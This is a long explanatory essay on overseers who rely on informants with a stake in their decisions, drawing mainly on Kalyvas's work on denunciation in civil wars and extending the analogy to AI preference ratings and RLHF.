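# When an overseer's information comes from parties with a stake in its decisions

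## What is the problem of the interested informant?

The problem of the interested informant arises when someone who must judge, punish or reward relies on information from people who stand to gain or lose by the decision. In a village during a civil war, for example, a farmer tells a patrol that a neighbour carries food to the rebels. The soldiers come from another province, know nobody in the village and will move on within days. They do not know that the two families have disputed a field for years, or that an arrest would settle the dispute.

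The case is invented, but many real ones resemble it. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas collects some in *The Ontology of “Political Violence”* (2003). In El Salvador, peasant families tried to resolve quarrels over land and water through their political groups, and violence followed. In the Indian state of Punjab, people filed false complaints that their opponents in a dispute had links with terrorists. Local factions in Afghanistan accused one another of belonging to the Taliban or al-Qaeda so that the US Air Force would bomb their rivals. Some officers saw the danger. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Kalyvas quotes a Guatemalan officer who told villagers to bring him the real guerrillas, not anyone they had a problem with "over a piece of land, over a cow, over a woman, over money".

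### Overseer, informant, stake and capture

An overseer is any party that judges, sanctions or rewards based on information. The soldiers are one example, and a government agency, a company or an AI system can also be an overseer. An informant is anyone who gives an overseer a report, a rating or a document. The informant's stake is what they gain or lose from the overseer's decision, such as the disputed field. It excludes payment for the information, such as a bounty for naming rebels. A stake need not be material. Kalyvas notes that many people who accuse a neighbour gain only the pleasure of seeing a rival punished.

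An overseer is captured when its decisions serve its informants' ends instead of its own. (An AI system's "own" ends are those its developer or operator has set for it.) In one Guatemalan town, a nearly pure case, the army's local agents staged fake battles and painted guerrilla slogans on walls to persuade the army that rebels had infiltrated the town. That belief gave the agents cover to run a protection and extortion racket. This kind of capture doesn't require bribes or a disloyal commander, because officers who follow their orders in good faith can still serve the informants' ends if the informants control what they believe.

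### False reports, interested reports and honest mistakes

An overseer has to distinguish false reports, interested reports and honest mistakes, which people easily confuse. A report is false if its content is untrue. It is interested if the informant has a stake in the overseer's decision, though it may still be true. An honest mistake is a false report from someone who believes it.

An informant with a private motive can still give accurate information, as one did in the Norwegian village of Telavaag during the Second World War. The German occupiers learned that British agents were using the village as a transit point, so they burned it to the ground and deported all its men. Kalyvas writes that the information came from a woman who had discovered that she was not getting her share of the coffee and other goods the agents brought in. The occupiers' decision served their own aim of stopping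 the agents as well as her grievance, so this was not capture either.

Informants make honest mistakes more often than a focus on malice suggests. An American officer in Iraq said that the hooded local informants who picked out suspects for his troops made many mistakes. He still wanted them there because they knew the area better than the soldiers did.

An overseer also makes a mistake if it treats a stake as proof of a lie. After the war in Kosovo, US troops arrested a Serb whom an Albanian woman had accused of kidnapping her. They then learned that her family had been trying to force him to sell them his apartment. The army had no proof either way and decided that the accusation was false. It may well have been right, but wanting the apartment only gave the family a reason to lie, which is weaker than evidence that they did. The man could have kidnapped her even though her family wanted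 his apartment.

Even true reports can distort an overseer's work, because informants with a stake in its decisions choose which truths to pass on. Suppose villagers tell soldiers only about rebel helpers whose land they want. Every arrest is then correct, but the soldiers never hear about helpers whose land nobody wants. Checking each report against the facts would not reveal this pattern.

### Why the overseer cannot ignore interested parties

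An overseer can't solve this problem by disregarding everyone with a stake, because the people who have the information tend to have a stake too. An armed group has other ways to learn who is helping its enemy, but Kalyvas finds them poor. Captured papers and photographs are hard to interpret, and long detentions tend to produce false confessions, as, by many accounts, does torture. So the group depends on what residents volunteer. To accuse a particular person of a secret activity, a resident must know that person fairly well. People who gained access to the secret-police files of Romania and East Germany discovered that the informers were often colleagues, friends and relatives.

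People who are close enough to know things about each other also have things to quarrel over, such as a boundary between neighbours or an inheritance between siblings. Outsiders avoid these quarrels but lack the knowledge. In 1864 an inspector general of the Union army saw that many soldiers in Missouri had local enemies whom they wanted to punish, and he recommended bringing in troops from other states. Those troops would have arrived without grudges, but they would also have been much worse at telling a good report from a bad one. Kalyvas raises this objection to rotating agents in general.

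### What a single report is worth

Informants can produce mostly false reports even when they are much more likely to report the guilty than the innocent. Suppose a district has 1,000 residents, of whom 20 help the rebels. Each guilty resident has a 30% chance of being reported, and each innocent one has a 2% chance. (These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.) A guilty resident is then fifteen times as likely to be reported as an innocent one.

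| | Residents | Chance of a report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Innocent | 980 | 0.02 | 19.6 |

On average, the soldiers receive 25.6 reports, of which 6, or about 23%, are true. Most are false because the innocent outnumber the guilty by 49 to 1, which outweighs the fact that a guilty person is fifteen times as likely to be reported. Statisticians call the share of guilty people in the population the base rate, and overlooking it is a well-known error.

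A report is still informative because it raises the chance that the person is guilty from 2% to 23%, which is reason enough to look more closely. But it is a bad basis for punishment. Soldiers who acted on every report would punish about 20 innocent people and 6 guilty ones, and would miss the other 14 guilty residents. A second report would improve the odds only to the extent that the two informants are independent.

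If 200 of the 1,000 residents had helped the rebels instead, the same probabilities would yield 60 true reports and 16 false ones, so 79% would be true even though the informants were no more honest. An overseer therefore cannot judge its informants' honesty from the share of reports that turn out to be true unless it has some idea of how common guilt is.

The example of the 20 guilty residents also shows the effect of ignoring interested parties. If people with a stake sent half the true reports and half the false ones, discarding their reports would leave 3 true reports and about 10 false ones. The share of true reports would still be 23%, but the soldiers would hear about 3 guilty people instead of 6. If interested people sent 3 of the true reports but 15 of the false ones, discarding their reports would raise the share of true reports to about 40%, but the soldiers would still miss half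 the guilty people they would otherwise have heard about. Whether a stake is a useful warning sign thus depends on how much more often it lies behind false reports than behind true ones, which an overseer seldom knows.

### How AI systems take in such information

AI systems receive information from interested parties through three main channels.

- Reports about other people: in DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI uses, a language model summarises tips from the public to Immigration and Customs Enforcement and recommends a case category for each.
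- Ratings of answers: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT for which the company used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal.
- Supplied documents: an AI assistant often reads web pages or uploaded files before it answers, and whoever wrote them may want it to answer in a particular way.

Ratings are used to change the model itself. A language model starts out as a program that predicts how a text continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large model at this stage that completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then ran on into unrelated scraps of internet text. Developers turn such a program into an assistant through further training, part of which uses preference feedback, meaning ratings or comparisons of a model's answers. The best-known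 method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.

Lambert describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train the assistant on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to questions at all. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking a person which of two answers to the same question is better. Comparisons work well because recognising the better of two answers is far easier than writing a good one. The developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the last step, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

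The reward model usually rests on a simple formula, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) sets out as part of the standard method. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to question x. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The probability that a person chooses A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula does not represent why a person chose A, so it treats a considered judgement, a slip of the finger and an attempt to steer the model in the same way.

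Because the scores only approximate what people want, developers add a penalty in the last step that grows as the assistant's behaviour drifts from that of an earlier version (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The penalty limits how much training can exploit flaws in the reward model, but it does not remove bias that the raters introduced.

Here the developer is the overseer and the raters are its informants. Some raters are paid labellers and others are ordinary users of the finished product. Users are worth hearing because, like the villagers, they see things the overseer does not. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users on untrue answers, together with other comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than its predecessor. But users can also have a stake in what the model learns.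 A shopkeeper, for example, might rate answers by whether they recommend the shop.

A neighbour either helps the rebels or does not, but a preference typically has no "true label", as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, because people can legitimately prefer different answers. A rating is therefore false when it misstates what the rater thinks of the answer. A rater who likes an answer because they overlooked an error in it has made an honest mistake. In some fields, developers can do without raters. Programs can check the solutions to many mathematical problems, and developers now train models directly on such checks. Human ratings matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact or good judgement, and misleading ratings of these qualities are also the hardest to detect.

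### Limits of the comparison with civil war

Armed groups and AI systems are analogous in that both cases involve a party with power that depends on what other people choose to tell it. Two differences limit what one case can teach about the other.

One difference is the severity of the harm. In the wars that Kalyvas studies, an accusation could get a person killed, and the accuser had to fear revenge from the victim's family. That fear is central to his theory of when people accuse their neighbours, but someone who clicks a button under a chatbot's answer has little reason to feel it. A misleading click does little damage by itself. Tips to a law-enforcement agency fall in between, since they can lead to an arrest.

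The other difference is scale. A member of a rebel committee in a Greek village told Kalyvas about a young man who kept accusing another villager of speaking against the organisation. The committee member ignored the accusations because he knew that the young man was in love with the villager's sister and that the villager had interfered. *How Humans Help LLMs* reports that developers pool millions of preference samples from public and private sources, and nobody can know the informants behind them that well. Pooling does let developers detect patterns that a village committee would never see, such as a group of accounts that always rate alike. But errors also affect more people, because training on misleading ratings changes the answers that every user of the model receives, whereas a patrol that believes the wrong farmer harms people in one village.

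## Why do people denounce their neighbours to armed groups?

People denounce their neighbours to armed groups out of loyalty to a cause, to settle private quarrels, or for both reasons. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that such motives are common almost everywhere and that a few willing informants are enough to start the killing. Grudges therefore can't explain why residents informed on each other in one village and kept quiet in the next. He focuses on the danger of informing. A resident who names a neighbour to one side may be killed if the neighbour's family reports the resident to the other side. The likelihood of that depends on who controls the village.

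### How armed groups and residents produce violence together

Kalyvas calls the division that defines a civil war as a whole, such as class, religion or ethnicity, its master cleavage. Towns and villages also have their own divisions, which often have little to do with the master cleavage. In one northern Spanish town, the main division of the early 1930s began when two doctors competed for the post of official town doctor, which came with a state-guaranteed practice. Many families took sides. Residents later described the conflict in terms of liberals and conservatives, but most agreed that the basic issues had been local and personal.

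Such rivalries can determine who is killed. Alfred McCoy investigated the 1942 assassinations of eight prominent men in the Philippine province of Iloilo, then under Japanese occupation, and traced every one to a prewar contest for mayor or a council seat. On the island of Leyte, Elmer Lear found that the anti-Japanese guerrillas drew their supporters from the faction that had lost the last election, because the Japanese had drafted the winners into serving the occupation.

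Kalyvas argues that such killings in civil wars often have both private and political sources. Writers on civil war have tended to choose one or the other, attributing the killings either to private violence that breaks out once authority collapses or to people acting as members of groups with opposed beliefs. In Kalyvas's account, an armed group has weapons and wants to stop people from helping its rival, but it doesn't know who they are. A resident knows the neighbours and may want one of them gone, but most people are unwilling to kill with their own hands. He calls the result joint production. In Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War, for example, class determined which families were in danger, so concierges and maids could turn on the well-off households in their buildings. But a resident told Kalyvas that concierges often picked their victims because of personal grudges.

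If violence is a joint product, residents can also prevent it by withholding names. Kalyvas describes how this happened in June 1944 in Ermioni, a Greek town of about 2,200 people. German troops had arrested several men whom residents accused of belonging to EAM, the rebel organisation that had run the town since the previous year. An assembly of eighty residents voted by secret ballot on whether to hand fifteen local men over to the Germans, and chose to deport more than half of them. The result surprised everyone, so a smaller committee asked for advice in nearby Kranidi. The committee there had just learned that the Germans had shot six men it had handed over in a similar way, and it recommended freeing all the prisoners. Ermioni freed them, and when the rebels came back, the freed men persuaded them not to take reprisals.

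### Political and malicious denunciation

A denunciation is political if the informant acts mainly out of loyalty to a cause or an authority. A student who worked for the Vietcong, the communist rebels in South Vietnam, said he denounced his friends because he saw them as the enemy and wanted them dead so that there would be peace. Political informants may benefit if their side wins, but that isn't their main reason for informing.

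A denunciation is malicious if the informant acts mainly for private reasons. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick writes that people in the Soviet Union used denunciations to try to disgrace professional rivals, punish former spouses and evict neighbours from crowded communal flats. Whole communities can do this too. An American in Vietnam remarked that agents only ever called air strikes on villages other than their own.

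Many cases are hard to classify. A poor farmer who denounces a landowner may be acting out of class feeling, but if he picks one landowner out of many, he may also have a private reason. War also creates new grudges. The Germans learned much about the Greek resistance from people the partisans had mistreated. Elsewhere, people denounced neighbours to clear their own names. The motive does not settle whether a report is true. The woman who informed on Telavaag had a private grievance, but her report was accurate.

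Researchers can seldom check motives directly because informing carries a stigma. During his fieldwork in Greece, Kalyvas met several people who admitted to acts of violence but nobody who admitted to denouncing anyone. Most other studies of denunciation rely on the archives of large bureaucracies in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and few armed groups in civil wars leave such files. Kalyvas thinks malicious denunciations are more common than political ones, but he has no count. He therefore built a model that works for either motive and requires only that the informant want the other person removed.

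### Fear of retaliation

Many people who had reason to denounce someone kept quiet out of fear. A Greek villager knew which leftists had caused his uncle's death but did not report them to the right-wing authorities because partisans were still roaming the village. In Vietnam, intelligence from the countryside declined once the government could no longer protect its agents. The historian David Elliott writes that people with grudges against the rebels found that revenge had become much riskier.

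Armed groups often promise informants anonymity but can rarely guarantee it in a small community. In one Greek village, the Germans brought a hooded informant to the square to point out members of the resistance, and so many villagers recognised him that he had to take the hood off. Malicious informants are easier to identify than those with purely political motives, because their neighbours know whom they have quarrelled with.

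A victim's family usually retaliates through counter-denunciation, which means denouncing the informant to the rival armed group. To do this, the family must have access to that group, the group must be able to reach the informant, and the family must believe it will be safe from further revenge. These conditions depend on control, meaning how far one armed group rules a place and keeps its rival out. If the government kills a man in a place it firmly controls, his family has no rebels nearby to turn to.

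### When a resident denounces

Kalyvas turns this argument into a formal model in chapter 7 of the book. He divides territory into five zones. The government fully controls zone 1, and the rebels fully control zone 5. The government is dominant in zone 2 and the rebels in zone 4, but the weaker side can still operate in both zones. In zone 3 the two sides are equally strong, which is called parity.

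Two residents live in the same village. One supports the government and can denounce the other to it, while the other supports the rebels and can do the same in reverse. Four quantities matter to each of them:

- x is the value that the resident places on the rival's removal.
- y is the cost of being killed in return. Kalyvas assumes that y is larger than x, because one's own death generally far outweighs the satisfaction of removing an enemy.
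- q is the chance that the victim's family retaliates through counter-denunciation.
- p is the chance that the armed group acts on the report and kills the person named.

Denouncing adds the following amount to the resident's expected payoff:

p(x − qy)

Keeping quiet adds nothing, so the resident denounces when x is greater than q times y, that is, when q is less than x/y. Kalyvas ran a simulation with x = 33 and y = 100, values he chose because they seemed reasonable, not because he had measured them. With these values, the resident denounces if the chance of retaliation is below 33%.

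Whether the resident denounces the rival doesn't depend on p, the chance that the group acts on the report, as long as p is above zero. If the group ignores the report, the resident gains nothing, but the rival's family has no death to avenge. A lower p therefore reduces the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion.

In the model, a resident's decision to denounce doesn't depend on whether the other resident denounces. Being denounced does a resident the same harm whether or not they have also informed, so nobody becomes safer by informing first. This is a strong simplification, because in reality a dead rival can't go to the rebels, which gives a frightened person a reason to inform first. Political scientists call the general problem the security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself look like threats to the other. The security dilemma suggests that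 violence should be greatest where the two sides are evenly matched, and Kalyvas acknowledges that he predicts the opposite.

Informants are less likely to face retaliation as their own side gains control. The table applies his values of x and y to the five zones, using chances of retaliation made up for illustration.

| Zone | Control | q for the government's informant | x − qy | q for the rebels' informant | x − qy |
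|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government only | 0 | 33 | 1 | −67 |
| 2 | Mostly government | 0.15 | 18 | 0.85 | −52 |
| 3 | Equal | 0.5 | −17 | 0.5 | −17 |
| 4 | Mostly rebel | 0.85 | −52 | 0.15 | 18 |
| 5 | Rebel only | 1 | −67 | 0 | 33 |

The government's supporter gains by denouncing in zones 1 and 2, and the rebels' supporter gains in zones 4 and 5. At parity, both lose by denouncing. Kalyvas compares their position to nuclear deterrence, since each could have the other killed but would probably die as a result.

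In the model, both residents stay silent when control is equal only if the chance of retaliation is greater than x/y, an assumption Kalyvas states in a footnote. If they hated each other enough to value the other's removal at 60 instead of 33, each would accept a risk of up to 60%, and with a 50% chance of retaliation both would denounce. The model thus shows that mutual fear can keep a contested village quiet, but evidence is needed to tell whether people are afraid enough.

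### When an armed group acts on what it hears

The model covers the armed group as well as informants. The group has to decide whether killing is worthwhile, which depends partly on how many residents are defecting. In this literature, defecting means helping the rival side. If i is the benefit of defecting, u the loss from being caught and c the chance of being caught, defecting stops being worthwhile once c × u exceeds (1 − c) × i. For example, someone who gains 10 by helping the rival side and loses 100 if caught should stop when the chance of being caught passes about 9%.

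Where one armed group has full control, the chance of being caught is so high that only would-be martyrs defect. Where a group is dominant but its rival can still operate, highly committed people also defect. Where the two sides are equally strong, many residents help both. Stuart Herrington, an American adviser in Vietnam, described how a rice farmer in Hiep Hoa could attend a rebel rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The Vietcong would then report that 90% of the villagers supported the revolution, while the government's village chief reported that more than 95% had voted.

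An armed group gains from violence that removes defectors and deters others from defecting. It loses if the violence turns people against it, which is likely when the victims are innocent and the survivors can seek protection from its rival. Kalyvas therefore expects a group to kill only where it has both a reason to and information it can trust.

Where the two sides have equal control, an armed group has a reason to use violence but doesn't know whom to target. Many residents are helping the enemy, but nobody dares to name them, and killing at random would drive people to the other side. Where a group has full control, residents can inform safely, but there are hardly any defectors to find. A group has both a reason and the information only where it is dominant but not in full control. Kalyvas therefore predicts selective violence (violence aimed at particular people for what they are believed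 to have done) by the government in zone 2 and by the rebels in zone 4. He expects any attacks on places where a group's rival is strong to be indiscriminate, such as shelling a village, because the group has few informants there.

He contrasts this with conventional war, where violence occurs at the front line. In a war without front lines, evenly contested villages are the nearest equivalent, but the model predicts that civilians there will be relatively safe from selective violence.

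### Reporting is safest where reports are least likely to be true

When an armed group fully controls an area, residents can inform safely, but few of the people they name are likely to be guilty. In the earlier example of a district with 1,000 residents, 23% of the reports were true when 20 residents were guilty. If only one were guilty, about 1.5% of the reports would be true.

Armed groups can't work out such percentages, but Kalyvas assumes that they reason in a similar way. They judge how reliable denunciations are overall by how common they think defection is. Where the rival group is absent, they conclude that most reports are false and ignore them, and residents eventually stop sending them. A group in full control also needs informants less because it can watch the population directly. Residents therefore fail to get rid of their enemies where denouncing them is safest.

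An overseer therefore can't measure wrongdoing by counting reports. In the model, residents have the most to gain from informing where the fewest people are helping the enemy, and good reason to keep quiet where many are. A commander who compared two villages by their number of denunciations could easily send troops to the wrong one.

The discount works only if the group applies it, and groups may not always do so. A group that has just taken over an area may use violence to consolidate its hold, even if few of its rival's supporters remain. Kalyvas allows for some of this. He expects violence under full control to mostly take forms other than killing, such as imprisonment, and to serve other purposes, such as punishing ordinary crime.

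An armed group may also have little reason to correct its mistakes. Kalyvas argues that killings can deter people from defecting even when many victims are innocent, as long as people believe the group chooses its targets carefully. Helping the enemy is usually secret, so neighbours often can't tell whether a victim was guilty. An Algerian recalled that when the FLN, the group fighting for independence from France, killed people whom nobody had suspected, others concluded that they must have been traitors. If residents reason like this, an informant can have a personal enemy killed and the killing will still make others more obedient to the group. But a victim whom everyone knows to be innocent damages the group's reputation for choosing carefully.

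### The test in the Argolid

Kalyvas tested the theory in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, with evidence from the Greek Civil War of the 1940s. The region suited this test because its population was ethnically homogeneous, so ethnic differences couldn't explain why some villages suffered more than others. *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, his summary of a related research project, reports that his fieldwork covered about seventy villages. He used interviews, court archives and published histories to reconstruct what happened in each village, and compared the level of control there with the violence.

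Kalyvas calls the results "broadly supportive" in *Empirics II*, the chapter that reports the test. He got direct evidence of joint production from a member of a rebel committee, who said that local people like himself had directed the partisans and that an arrest meant locals had denounced someone. Kalyvas also found that villages whose residents had often gone to court before the war did not suffer more violence during it. Lawsuits are a crude measure of grudges, but the finding supports his view that old quarrels alone can't explain where people died.

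In some places the model predicted killings that did not happen. Kalyvas suggests that residents who had protected each other under pressure later felt obliged to return the favour, even when denouncing someone would have benefited them, as the Ermioni prisoners who interceded with the rebels appear to have done. In other places the model predicted too little violence, and he thinks a desire for revenge led people to risk their own safety. Even so, most acts of revenge took place where retaliation was unlikely, as the model predicts. Kalyvas offers both explanations for cases the model got wrong, so they need separate tests.

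He then studied Almopia, a region of northern Greece with deep ethnic divisions, and found considerably less violence than in the Argolid. He attributes most of the difference to military conditions, such as the two sides' resources and the government's ability to move people out of the mountains and closer to defended towns. To the extent that the ethnic divisions had a separate effect, they reduced violence by acting as a deterrent where control was contested. Kalyvas warns against generalising from two regions.

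Kalyvas both devised the theory and assembled the Greek data, so evidence from another war matters more. During the Vietnam War, the US military kept records of security in individual hamlets, which Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher analysed in a 2009 study. The Vietcong used selective violence much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in hamlets that they fully controlled, that were evenly contested or that the government dominated. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled hamlets under full Vietcong control most heavily. In *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), Kalyvas describes both patterns as consistent with his predictions. He helped to carry out this test too, but he had not collected the records, so it is harder to suspect that he classified who controlled each hamlet to fit the theory.

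### Criticism: informants are not the only source

Other researchers have found selective violence in places where the model predicts that people will be too frightened to inform. Gonzalo Vargas (2009) studied Barrancabermeja, a Colombian city where right-wing paramilitaries took several neighbourhoods from left-wing guerrillas. The paramilitaries killed selectively even in areas that the guerrillas almost controlled. Vargas explains that they got their intelligence mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides, not from civilians. Former guerrillas can name old comrades from a safe distance, so the danger that keeps civilians quiet deters them much less.

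Vargas also questions the assumption that armed groups kill to stop people from helping the enemy. In areas the paramilitaries already controlled, they killed to run protection rackets, defend their trade in stolen petrol and enforce rules of conduct. The guerrillas relied more on kidnapping and seizing property than on killing, so a study that counts only deaths would underestimate their violence.

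Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found a similar discrepancy in the West Bank and Gaza. Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled than in areas where its own control was incomplete. The researchers attribute this to the quality of Israel's information. They revise the model so that one side can be far stronger than the other and the weaker side can consist of rival factions, in this case Fatah and Hamas. The stronger side can then obtain information and kill selectively deep inside its opponents' territory.

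In an unpublished 2012 paper on Vietnam, Rex Douglass argues that a group can frighten people into informing. He found that the government's selective violence fell disproportionately on contested areas and areas partly under rebel control, where residents should have feared the rebels too much to speak. Communities that provided more information suffered more selective violence but less indiscriminate violence. Douglass suggests that the threat of indiscriminate violence made silence dangerous too. In the model, keeping quiet then no longer has a payoff of zero, so residents may accept a higher risk of retaliation for informing.

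*Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019), by the sociologist Patrick Bergemann, compares denunciation in the Spanish Inquisition, Romanov Russia and Nazi Germany. Bergemann finds that when authorities use threats or rewards, people denounce others to save themselves or to collect the reward. Without threats or rewards, those who come forward often act out of personal resentment. Germans under the Nazis, for instance, filed many petty and false complaints. He does not find that loyalty to the regime was the main reason in either situation.

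Bergemann's comparison suggests that an overseer can't get disinterested information by forcing everyone to report. Volunteers want a particular person punished, so their reports reflect local quarrels. People under threat mainly want to satisfy the authority, which they can do by naming anyone it is likely to believe guilty. Coercion may produce reports from people who have no grudge against the person they name, but it also gives them a reason to accuse someone when they know nothing.

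None of Bergemann's three cases was a civil war, and victims' families had no rival army to denounce the informant to. Nazi Germany still fits one part of Kalyvas's argument, since a state in full control made informing safe and received many worthless reports. It fits less well with his expectation that residents stop sending reports nobody believes. People may keep informing as long as the authorities act on some complaints.

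### Criticism: prewar rivalry, ideology and changing control

Laia Balcells (2010) argues that political rivalry from before a war can matter more than territorial control during it. She studied the Spanish Civil War, which regular armies fought along front lines. Each side fully controlled the territory behind its own lines, so Kalyvas's model would predict little killing there, yet both sides killed many civilians. Balcells found that the first wave of violence was worst in communities where the prewar elections had been close. Later waves were worst in places that had suffered most in the first, which suggests that revenge was a motive.

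Her results concern a different kind of war from the one Kalyvas modelled. In Spain the armed groups grew out of existing political parties, so they needed much less private information to identify the other side's supporters. Kalyvas himself had written that denunciation matters less where political loyalties are public knowledge. Both accounts can therefore be right, but Balcells shows that Kalyvas's model can't serve as a general theory of violence against civilians.

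Other critics focus on the armed groups themselves. Jeremy Weinstein argues in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that well-funded groups attract opportunists, who abuse civilians, while poorer groups have to rely on committed recruits and show more restraint. Amelia Hoover (2011) puts more weight on ideology. She found that in El Salvador's civil war, the training and political education that groups gave their fighters helped explain how much violence they used and what kinds. In Kalyvas's model, two groups with equal control respond to a denunciation in the same way. If Hoover is right, one might investigate it while the other acted on it at once.

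The model is also static, because residents assume that whoever is in control today will stay in control. Jennifer Ziemke, using data from Angola, found that armed groups were more likely to abuse civilians when they were losing ground, a pattern that depends on changes in control as well as its level. A resident who expected the rebels to return next month would also hesitate to denounce a neighbour, even where the government was dominant today.

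Kalyvas defends the assumption by arguing that people in civil wars often do think this way. Communications break down, so they know little beyond their own district, and many expect the war to be short. In 1984, insurgents in Mozambique told residents at a village meeting that the government would never return. When Kalyvas asked people in Greece why anyone had denounced a neighbour if there was even a small chance of being killed for it, they compared it to the way local people drove dangerously even though they knew the risk.

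In his 2012 reply, Kalyvas treats most of the criticisms as ways to extend his model. He accepts that groups can get information from sources other than local civilians, that they kill for reasons other than deterring defection, that a conflict may involve more than two sides, and that rival groups can differ in organisation and methods. He suggests adding these possibilities to the basic model rather than inventing a new theory for each war. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) later uses game theory to combine his account of violence against civilians with James Fearon's theory that wars occur when bargaining fails.

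This approach makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. The original model ruled out selective violence at parity. If groups can also rely on deserters, interrogation and threats, the theory could fit selective violence in almost any zone, unless researchers specify beforehand which sources a group has. The claim that people volunteer names when they expect protection from revenge has held up better than the map of five zones. The violence that Vargas and Bhavnani's team found in unexpected places occurred there mainly because the armed groups did not depend on such volunteers.

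## How many denunciations were false, and did screening work?

Nobody knows what share of wartime denunciations were false, but the evidence suggests that false ones were common and that armed groups rarely managed to screen them out. Kalyvas reviewed accounts of many conflicts and concluded that the rate is impossible to estimate. Researchers often can't check whether an accused person secretly helped the enemy, because only the enemy knew. The few useful figures come from unusual cases in which a historian could read the other side's files or a government later admitted its mistakes.

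### Counts and impressions

The best test comes from Ireland, where the IRA killed people as informers between 1916 and 1923. The historian Peter Hart compared these killings with British police and intelligence records, which contain evidence of who was really informing. As Kalyvas reports, Hart found that very few of the victims had informed and that the IRA never suspected most of the people who had. A British intelligence report from 1921 also concluded that in every case but one, the person killed had given the British no information.

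Hart counted victims, not denunciations, and the IRA may have picked some victims on its own suspicion. The British files may also be incomplete, since a policeman who heard something from a neighbour might not have written down the neighbour's name. But missing names would have to be very common to close the gap Hart found.

In Peru, special courts tried people accused of helping the Shining Path, a Maoist rebel group. By the summer of 2000, the authorities had released 1,089 prisoners as innocent, through pardons or reversed sentences. The number of wrongful convictions may be higher, because some innocent people probably stayed in prison. Without the total number of convictions, the figure doesn't give an error rate. It also combines people whom a neighbour had falsely accused with people whom the police had wrongly suspected.

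The historian Robert Gellately cites a memorandum that the Berlin headquarters of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, sent to all its offices in 1941 about denunciations between relatives, especially husbands and wives. Officials there suspected that people were using the police for private ends the regime had never intended. The abuse was evidently common enough to need a new rule, but the memorandum concerns the accusers' motives and doesn't show how many accusations were false.

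American officers in Iraq gave more dramatic figures, but these are impressions. One said that out of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence, one had worked out. A soldier in Tal Afar thought the local informers "just pick people from another tribe or people who owe them money". Captain Todd Brown described informants who accused a man of leading al-Qaeda because he had stolen a cow or married a girl they had wanted to marry. Such impressions may exaggerate how many tips were false, because wasted raids are easy to remember and a tip that leads to an empty house may have been true the day before.

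Even a careful count of false denunciations would depend on whether the researcher counted accusations or informants. In 2003 the Colombian authorities arrested 74 people in the small town of Cartagena del Chairá on the word of one man, whom many residents accused of malice. If he lied about all of them, the researcher could record either 74 false accusations or one dishonest informant.

### Afghan strongmen and their rivals

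US forces in Afghanistan after 2001 relied on local strongmen to tell them who belonged to the Taliban or al-Qaeda, and some of these men named their own rivals. The journalist Anand Gopal, in *How to Create an Afghan Blackwater*, traces how this happened in Kandahar province. In December 2001 the militia leader Gul Agha Sherzai seized the local airfield with American backing and made himself governor. He then sold the Americans fuel, labour, gunmen and gravel, charging up to $100 for a load of gravel that normally cost $8. He also gave them intelligence. Special forces and CIA officers spent several hours a day reading reports, almost all of which came from Sherzai's network.

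Al-Qaeda had fled Afghanistan by April 2002, and nearly the whole Taliban cabinet had surrendered, so hardly anyone was left to report. The Americans still had orders to defeat terrorism, so they kept asking for names. Even honest informants would have sent mostly false reports, and Sherzai's men also had a motive to lie, because a false report could remove a rival or earn a reward.

One of the names was Hajji Burget Khan, an elderly tribal leader in the district of Maiwand. He had persuaded hundreds of former Taliban fighters to support the new government of Hamid Karzai. In May 2002 American soldiers raided his village at night, shot him and took away 55 people, nearly all of the village's adult men. He died of his injuries or in custody, and the Americans released the other captives after five days. He had been meeting senior Taliban leaders, as American intelligence reported, but he was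 trying to win them over to Karzai. Gopal writes that the case against him came almost entirely from Sherzai and his allies, and a member of the Kandahar government said that Sherzai saw Burget Khan as a threat.

Three months later US forces arrested all 95 police officers in one Maiwand precinct as members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Hajji Bashar, another tribal leader who supported the new government, had appointed them. Within days Sherzai's men had taken over the precinct. The Americans eventually released the officers, and a government spokesman admitted there had never been hard evidence against them.

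The Americans had information that should have made them doubt these reports. Bashar had spent several days at a US base in January 2002 telling officers what he knew about the Taliban, and he had handed the governor fifteen truckloads of weapons collected from former Taliban members. But Sherzai's claims sounded plausible because the Americans knew that the tribes in Maiwand had supported the Taliban when the movement first appeared, although they no longer did.

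Deception was only part of the problem. A former special forces soldier said that Hajji Gulalai, an ally of Sherzai who ran the local spy agency, supplied intelligence "and then we'd let him do whatever he wanted". At least some soldiers therefore knew that their informants were settling scores and accepted it in exchange for information.

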